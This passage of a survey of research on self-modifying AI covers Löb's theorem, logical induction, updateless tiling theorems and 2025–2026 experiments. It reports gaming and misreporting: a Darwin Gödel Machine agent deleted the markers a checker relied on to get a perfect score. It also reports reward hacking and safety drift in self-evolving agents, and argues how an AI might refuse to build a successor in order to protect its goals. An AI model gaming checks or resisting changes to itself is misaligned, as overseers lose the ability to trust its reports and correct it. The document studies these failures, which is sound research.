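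The argument works whenever each version fully trusts the proofs of the next, as in the unrestricted waterfall, where each agent believes the chain will end and the last agent will press the button. It fails for an agent that uses plain ZFC. The Löbian obstacle prevents that agent from trusting its next version's proof, so the agent presses the button itself. For this reason Fallenstein and Soares did not regard the obstacle as purely a nuisance, and they required any good solution to avoid bringing the paradox back.

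Parametric polymorphism meets this requirement. Suppose the agent must prove that the button gets pressed within κ + 1 steps, counting the present one. If κ is 0, the agent must press it now. The agent can't rule out that κ is 0, so it can't justify waiting. Fallenstein's restricted chain also avoids the paradox. "The button gets pressed eventually" is not a claim about every moment, so no system in the chain can rely on the next one's proof of it.

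### Reasoning about a smarter successor

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named the idea behind their model the Vingean principle, after Vernor Vinge, who emphasised how hard it is for people to predict what a smarter mind will do. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda for MIRI, explained it by comparing a "smart" drone with an artificial general running a whole war. Existing methods might verify that the drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but the general would be much harder to verify because it would have to invent strategies that nobody had listed beforehand.

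Yudkowsky (2016), in *Vingean reflection*, described the problem of an agent that has to approve a successor's design without knowing exactly what the successor will do. Reasoning about whether to trust such a successor is called Vingean reflection. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced *Vingean Reflection: Reliable Reasoning for Self-Improving Agents*, by Fallenstein and Soares. They argued that expected utility maximisation, the usual model of a rational agent, fails to capture the problem. An agent in that model rates each action by the average value of its possible results, weighted by probability. To rate building a successor this way, it would have to work out what the successor will do in each case.

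Fallenstein and Soares studied proofs because proofs are the clearest available example of abstract reasoning about a program, and because engineers already use formal methods where they need very high reliability, as in autopilot software. They doubted that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on proofs. The relevance of the results to real agents therefore depends on how much of the theory still holds when the agent is uncertain.

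Some of it survives when the uncertainty is about the outside world. In the 2014 model, the agent has a safe default action, such as doing nothing, and a clever but untrusted component that suggests alternatives. The agent accepts a suggestion only if it comes with a valid proof that

expected utility of the suggestion ≥ expected utility of the default.

The agent needs a definition of expected utility that it can use in proofs, and it must prove the inequality between two expected utilities with certainty, but it doesn't have to know what will happen or calculate either expected utility. The Löbian obstacle remains because a successor of the same design will act on its own proofs of such inequalities, and the agent has to infer that those inequalities are true.

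Fallenstein's restricted chain can handle this case if the agent values later rewards less, so that the weights on all future steps add up to a finite total. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and rewards between 0 and 1, everything after the tenth step is worth at most 1/1,024. The agent can then turn a comparison between two totals over infinitely many steps into a claim it can check at every finite horizon, which is the kind the chain allows. If a computer can calculate the expected rewards and weights exactly, as fractions, the agent can justify an unlimited series of rewrites.

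Uncertainty about mathematics is harder to handle. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and others had designed a system that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about its own probabilities. They hoped to avoid the Löbian obstacle by giving up perfect precision about what is true. Fallenstein showed that the system runs into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as proof-based systems do. Replacing "proved" with "very probable" is therefore not enough to escape these problems, though one failed system doesn't show that every probabilistic design will fail. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had offered only a crude extension of their model to expected utility, and they left open what standard a self-modifying agent that reasons with probabilities should use.

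Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented a principle of the form "if φ is provable, then φ" in HOL4, a program for building and checking proofs. To avoid contradiction, they assumed that certain very large infinite sets exist. They then extended the principle to model polymorphism, a relative of parametric polymorphism. The computer scientist Nada Amin later argued in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that self-modifying programs should attach a proof to each modification, and that progress in verification and large language models makes this idea worth revisiting.

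### Would tests be enough?

In October 2013, Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, defended their plans to three sceptical visitors: Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell; the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt; and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's transcript is titled *A conversation about MIRI strategy*.

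Steinhardt doubted that designers had to build safety in from the beginning. He thought that more technical work on safety would let them add it later in an AI's development. Amodei pointed out that engineers were using statistical methods to build perceptual systems, without safety in mind and without clearly understanding how the systems worked internally. He didn't see why an AI that contained one would have to be dangerous. Karnofsky expected the remaining problems to be much easier to study once there were advanced AIs to test.

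Yudkowsky accepted much of Amodei's point. He was happy to use a well-understood statistical vision system in a Friendly AI, because it would supply beliefs and not choose actions. He wanted much more rigour in the parts that control policy and self-modification, where one error could "twist the future purpose of the system". Builders who start with those critical parts can choose most of the others freely. He was much more pessimistic about adding those critical parts to an existing powerful system.

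Steinhardt thought that Yudkowsky trusted statistical evidence too little. Yudkowsky replied that he trusted a statistical guarantee to deliver exactly what it stated. After 1,000 successful draws from the same barrel, he would accept that the next draw had less than one chance in 1,000 of failing. But running a policy 10,000 times in simulation and then once in the real world is not drawing from the same barrel, and a superintelligence would change many conditions that had never varied in any test. Self-modification makes this harder, because every change to the code is "a potentially critical failure".

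He gave the example of an AI whose goal is to produce smiles. At first it can only do this by making people happy. Once it can produce smiles directly, it covers everything with smiley faces. Steinhardt called this an extraordinarily dysfunctional AI, and Amodei said its model of the world was very brittle. Yudkowsky answered that the AI had always understood the difference between a smile and happiness, but the programmers had misunderstood its goal, even after seeing 10,000 good results.

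The example is a good argument against inferring an AI's goal from its past behaviour, but a weaker one for proving that rewrites are safe, since even a flawless proof would only have preserved the goal of producing smiles.

Steinhardt's best argument was that an AI must already be robust to work at all, because the world changes all the time. The brain, for example, often keeps working after losing a part, and no single component makes its decisions. Amodei added that many potentially dangerous AIs might fail harmlessly first, because of some false belief about the world. Yudkowsky agreed that false beliefs tend to be discovered, since they lead to failed predictions, but he did not think this was true of mistaken goals. If an error changes 10% of an AI's utility function, he argued, nothing in the other 90% shows that the change was wrong.

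Steinhardt asked whether this would still hold if the AI had to learn its goals from evidence, as it does under external reference semantics. An error that damaged its learning about goals might then also damage its other beliefs, and so become visible. Yudkowsky agreed that new evidence could correct the goals of such an AI, but said that designers would have to build the link explicitly. He expected designing the link to be about 10% of the work, with the other 90% going into the rest of the AI so that the link kept working as the AI improved itself.

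Steinhardt, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky disagreed less about the role of proof than it first appeared. Steinhardt objected to relying entirely on theorem-proving, and Muehlhauser agreed that engineers would combine proofs with tests and backup hardware, as they do for a Mars probe. Yudkowsky called first-order logic, the usual language of formal proof, a poor fit for the outside world. He wanted proofs about the AI's own reasoning and wanted the AI to handle everything else with probabilities.

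Steinhardt had also assumed that Yudkowsky saw the Löbian obstacle as a real barrier to building AI, if only a small one. Yudkowsky said he valued it mainly because it was a problem "crisp enough that other people can work on". He thought it might have a simple solution that everyone had missed, or might never arise in the theory that AI designers eventually used.

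## Learned trust and systems that rewrite their own code, 2016 to 2026

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) at MIRI found a way for a reasoner to trust its later conclusions without first proving that they will be true. Their algorithm, described in *Logical Induction*, assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language, even one that nobody has proved or refuted, and revises these probabilities as it computes. Standard probability theory does not allow this kind of doubt, because it requires a reasoner to be at least as sure of a statement's consequences as of the statement itself. Under that rule, anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 should already be certain of the 87,653rd digit of π.

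The algorithm works like a market. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price is the reasoner's probability for the statement. Fairly fast programs called traders buy and sell the shares while a theorem prover slowly settles which statements are true. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the prices kept missing a simple pattern, some trader could profit from it forever, so the prices must eventually reflect the pattern. For example, if there is no quick way to predict the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit of π is 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows.

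A reasoner that trusts its later beliefs should satisfy something like

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p,

where ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to zero over time". If the reasoner learns that it will later give φ a probability above 80%, it should give φ at least about 80% now. This is the probabilistic counterpart of "if T proves φ, then φ", the inference that Löb's theorem blocks. Taken literally, it fails too. Let φ be the statement "I will later give φ a probability below 80%". If the reasoner learns that its later probability will be above 80%, it knows that φ is false. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, got around this by letting the reasoner learn only approximately whether its later probability will exceed the threshold. Their algorithm satisfies this blurred version.

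The result is about beliefs, not goals. It holds only in the long run and gives no useful limit on how wrong the reasoner may be at a given time. The algorithm also uses computing resources inefficiently and has no method for choosing which questions to work on.

Attempts to build a tiling agent on this foundation soon ran into problems. In an early result, Sam Eisenstat showed that an agent eventually expects to do at least as well by making its own choices as by handing them to another algorithm for a fixed number of steps. But the proof requires that the agent can work out the other algorithm's actions in advance, which it can't do for a smarter successor. The proof also fails if the number of steps keeps growing, because the agent may never trust all of them at once. Experience doesn't help much either, because an agent can't observe the effects of a rewrite it never makes.

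### Tiling with probabilities

Abram Demski, a former MIRI researcher, set out a new programme of work on tiling in 2024 and looked for collaborators. He knew of nobody else from the earlier work who was still pursuing it. The programme's main published result is a theorem in *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), cited in later work as "DHR25". The theorem concerns agents that maximise expected utility, so they do not need to prove that their successors' proofs are sound.

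The theorem uses updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the response it would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it was in. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Under most decision theories, an agent that has seen heads keeps its money. Before the toss, though, an agent that would pay on heads gains ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45 on average, so an agent that would refuse has a reason to rewrite itself into one that pays. An updateless agent already pays, so it doesn't have this reason to rewrite itself.

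Demski and colleagues made five assumptions:

- **Limited self-modification:** a rewrite changes the agent's response to exactly one other situation, and cannot force further rewrites.
- **Fine-grained fairness:** a rewrite is worth exactly as much as an outwardly identical ordinary action, given that the agent would already respond in the way the rewrite dictates.
- **Faith in joint argmax:** the agent expects its best response, described only as "whichever is best", to be worth at least as much as the best specific response it could name.
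- **Action coordination:** the agent is certain that the best response to the other situation, chosen separately, also belongs to the best combination of choices.
- **Knowledge of the decision procedure:** the agent is certain that it follows its own decision rule, though it need not know what the rule will choose.

Under these assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers a rewrite to its best ordinary action. By fairness, a rewrite is worth the same as an ordinary action combined with some fixed response elsewhere, which can't be worth more than the best ordinary action combined with the best response. By the third assumption, the agent loses nothing by leaving the response unspecified, and by the last two, it will choose the best one anyway.

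The theorem depends most on the third assumption, which Demski and colleagues compared to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing which move it is. They also called the limits on self-modification severe and presented the results as sketches. The theorem's setting also differs from the original problem, in which a seed AI rewrites itself because it isn't yet good at choosing. The theorem's agent already evaluates its choices so well that it has little to gain from a smarter successor.

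Demski and colleagues hoped to use logical induction to make the agent more realistic, but it is hard to combine with updateless decision theory. An updateless agent relies on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. The agent would also need to assign probabilities to complete descriptions of its own beliefs, which are too large for it to have considered. Demski had already worked with Martín Soto on a version of updateless decision theory for logical inductors, but that work did not yield a tiling theorem.

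*Tiling Without Omniscience*, a follow-up that had appeared by June 2026, lets the agent misjudge the value of its best choice by up to ε. The bound then becomes

value of a rewrite ≤ value of the best ordinary action + ε.

The error adds directly to the bound without being amplified. If utilities run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.03, the agent can prefer a rewrite by at most 0.03. Errors in the last two assumptions add to the bound in the same way. For an agent that learns from repeated choices, the average error approaches zero under further conditions. One version requires the agent's choices in different situations to be statistically independent. Another requires the agent to keep trying every combination of ordinary actions, though less and less often.

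An agent can keep making serious errors forever even if its average error approaches zero. Suppose it makes one in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and none in between. After a million rounds, it has made 1,000 serious errors, in only 0.1% of the rounds, and it will keep making more. If each error has the same chance of permanently damaging the agent's goals, the agent will almost certainly lose them eventually, and the theorem doesn't rule this out. The theorem also assumes that the agent and its successor share one set of learned probabilities, so it doesn't cover a successor that has its own.

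### A fixed top level

One reader of Demski's plans asked whether all this was necessary, since designers could keep one level of the learning algorithm fixed and let everything beneath it become very powerful. The system would never have to approve a replacement for the fixed level, so it might be easier to show that the system would end up with the properties the designers wanted.

Demski partly conceded the point. He had lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem and now preferred to prove safety properties of a whole system, including that those properties persist. But he doubted that a fixed learning algorithm would confine what it learned. If designers don't understand what the algorithm has produced, they can't rule out that it contains agents with their own views on self-improvement. He also didn't think designers could rely on what the system would eventually converge to,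 since an interesting learning system would take too long to get there. The reader answered that good enough guarantees about the system would show that such inner agents were too limited to improve themselves.

The proposal has an advantage over Lenat's sealed code in Eurisko if the fixed level runs outside the system's reach. But the fixed level has to judge the rest of the system by evidence that the system may be able to change. In one experiment, a working self-modifying program did change the evidence used to judge it.

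### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proofs in Schmidhuber's design with tests. The system begins with one coding agent, a Python program that gives a language model one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The agent reads logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature, and writes it into a copy of its code. The system tests the copy on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. Even weak agents can still be picked, because a change that lowers the score may lead to a better one later.

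After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the test problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Most of the changes Zhang and colleagues described were practical, such as replacing a piece of text without overwriting the whole file, or making several attempts and choosing the best. The gains carried over to a different language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the first agent scored 19.0% and the best one 59.5%. When Zhang and colleagues kept the agent that makes the changes fixed, progress soon levelled off.

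The system rewrote much less of itself than its name suggests. The language model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour, never changed. The agents also could not alter the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. Two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can also edit the procedure that modifies them, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

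In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix a fault in the language model. With very long inputs, the model sometimes made up a command and its result, such as a list of passed tests, without running anything. To catch this, the agent's code added markers to its log whenever it actually used a tool. A checking program counted any appearance of these markers in the model's own text as a false output.

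The program that checked for invented results was hidden from the agents and outside their control, but it depended on markers that the agents' own code produced. Agent 96 made some real progress and scored 1.67. Agent 114 got a perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the markers from its log, despite instructions not to change them. The checker then found nothing to report, although the model could still invent results. Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of cheating was more common when they did not hide the checker from the agents.

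This result fits Yudkowsky's warning about evolution, since the selection process rewarded the score regardless of whether the agent had earned it honestly. It doesn't show that the agent wanted to deceive anyone. Zhang and colleagues reported no sign of malicious behaviour and suggested that future designers might include an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest of the system. Agent 114 shows that such a part would also need evidence the rest of the system couldn't edit.

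### Drift in behaviour and changes to goals

The most detailed evidence on how self-modification affects safety comes from *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested agents before and after the agents revised their own model weights, memory, tools or workflow. In one experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through software problems for three rounds and saved the strategies it learned. In another, a program searched for a better workflow for Qwen2.5-72B over 20 rounds. The researchers then gave both agents requests for harmful code from the RedCode-Gen benchmark. As simple fixes, they tried telling the first agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules and adding a safety instruction to the second agent's workflow.

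| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Successful attacks | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The seemingly harmless new workflow made three attempts at each task and picked the best, which often meant the most detailed. For harmful requests, the most detailed answer tended to be the most dangerous.

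Safety declined in different ways depending on what changed. When models trained themselves on coding tasks they had invented, their safety scores fell gradually over 200 training steps, though the tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful. A simulated customer-service agent stayed stable for 50 rounds and then suddenly got worse. It had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings.

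Neither the memory test nor the workflow test changed the language model's weights. Without its memories, the first agent would have gone back to refusing 99.4% of the requests, so the drift in its behaviour is poor evidence that it had acquired a new goal. Ordinary retraining can also weaken a model's refusals. Because the tests compare each agent with its earlier self, they don't show whether changes an agent makes to itself are worse than similar changes made by people.

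*SEABench* (2026) makes a closer comparison by pairing each self-modifying agent with one that doesn't modify itself. The agents used Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna. The self-modifying agents usually completed more tasks but failed on safety where their partners did not. However, a stress test had searched for such cases, and the benchmark counts a failure only if the partner stayed safe. The results are therefore good evidence that self-modification can cause safety failures, but they can't show how common those failures are.

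An agent's behaviour can also drift without the agent rewriting itself. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), coding agents increasingly broke their written instructions when someone kept urging them to, citing a value such as security or privacy. Their code and instructions stayed the same, so the drift came from pressure that accumulated during the task.

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) reports the closest experiment to a deliberate rewrite of goals. Stroganov let six models write and revise their own system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation. The models were Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Grok-4 and Gemini-3 Pro. Each model had three runs under each of three kinds of instruction, for a total of 54 runs: to do as it liked, to make itself happier, or to make itself better.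 All the models tended to write that they valued honesty, clarity and curiosity. The wording changed a lot, but these values lasted through many revisions, including in a GPT-4o run that reached 101.

This is weak evidence that goals survive self-modification. Stroganov measured the prompts' content, not the models' behavior. The prompts also started empty, so they held no goals to preserve. The model that wrote each revision had the same trained weights throughout, so it may have kept restating the values it learned in training.

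*SAHOO* (2026) proposes a "Goal Drift Index" that combines several measures of how far a model has moved from its starting point. Comparing every version with the original avoids one problem Goertzel raised, that each version might judge the next by a standard that has already drifted. But some of the index's signals, such as changes in vocabulary, could change independently of the model's goals. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes the difficulty of telling unauthorised drift from changes that people intended, and treats testing whether standards survive repeated revisions as an open problem.

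### How people and AI build successors

Unlike the seed AI that Yudkowsky pictured, today's language models have no separate, readable goal system. Whatever goals a model has are spread through its weights, along with everything else it has learned. Developers usually make a successor by training a model on text, examples and feedback, so its goals depend on that training rather than simply carrying over from the previous model.

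The model also works with people, who decide what to train and when to release it. Existing models write code, run experiments, produce training data and grade answers.

This arrangement gives people chances to notice a problem that a seed AI working alone would miss. It also means that a current model may influence its successor indirectly. A model that grades training answers badly could change the next model's goals without editing any code or intending any change. The tiling theorems do not yet cover this, because they concern whether an agent would approve a particular rewrite, and here no single agent makes the decision.

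### Reasons for an AI not to build a successor

Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that an AI that cares about its goals would reject edits likely to harm them. It follows that such an AI may also have a reason not to build a more powerful successor if nobody can verify the successor's goals, because the successor might work against the AI's goals.

How strong this reason is depends on the alternatives. Let p be the chance that the successor shares the AI's goals, S the value to the AI if it does, F the value if it does not, and V the value of building nothing. If S is greater than F, building is worthwhile only if

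p > (V − F) / (S − F).

With V = 50, S = 100 and F = 0, the AI needs more than a 50% chance that its goals will survive. If the successor would be only slightly more useful, with S = 55, the AI needs about 91%. If S is 100 but a rival will build a powerful system anyway, so that doing nothing is worth only 20, the threshold falls to 20%. Competition could therefore push a cautious AI to accept a successor it doesn't trust.

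An AI could also start with improvements that seem easier to check, such as better tools, and leave its weights alone. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved its scores considerably this way. But the workflow that Shao and colleagues tested was the same kind of change, and it cut refusals from 36.3% to 5.6%. An AI might approve such a change without realising that it needed checking.

The argument also depends on the AI having lasting goals, considering how a successor might affect them, and having a say in whether the successor is built. Current models give little support for this. In Stroganov's experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 stopped revising its prompt in every run, usually within three revisions, but the reason it gave was that more changes without evidence of a problem would be "dishonest", not that it might lose its goals. GPT-4o stopped on its own in only 11% of runs. When a company trains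 the successor, one model's reluctance may not stop the project, since the company can use another model or do the work itself.

An AI designed with external reference semantics would have less reason to refuse. It would treat its present goals as possibly mistaken, so it could welcome a successor that understood the right goals better. It would still need some way to tell such a successor from one whose goals had merely drifted.
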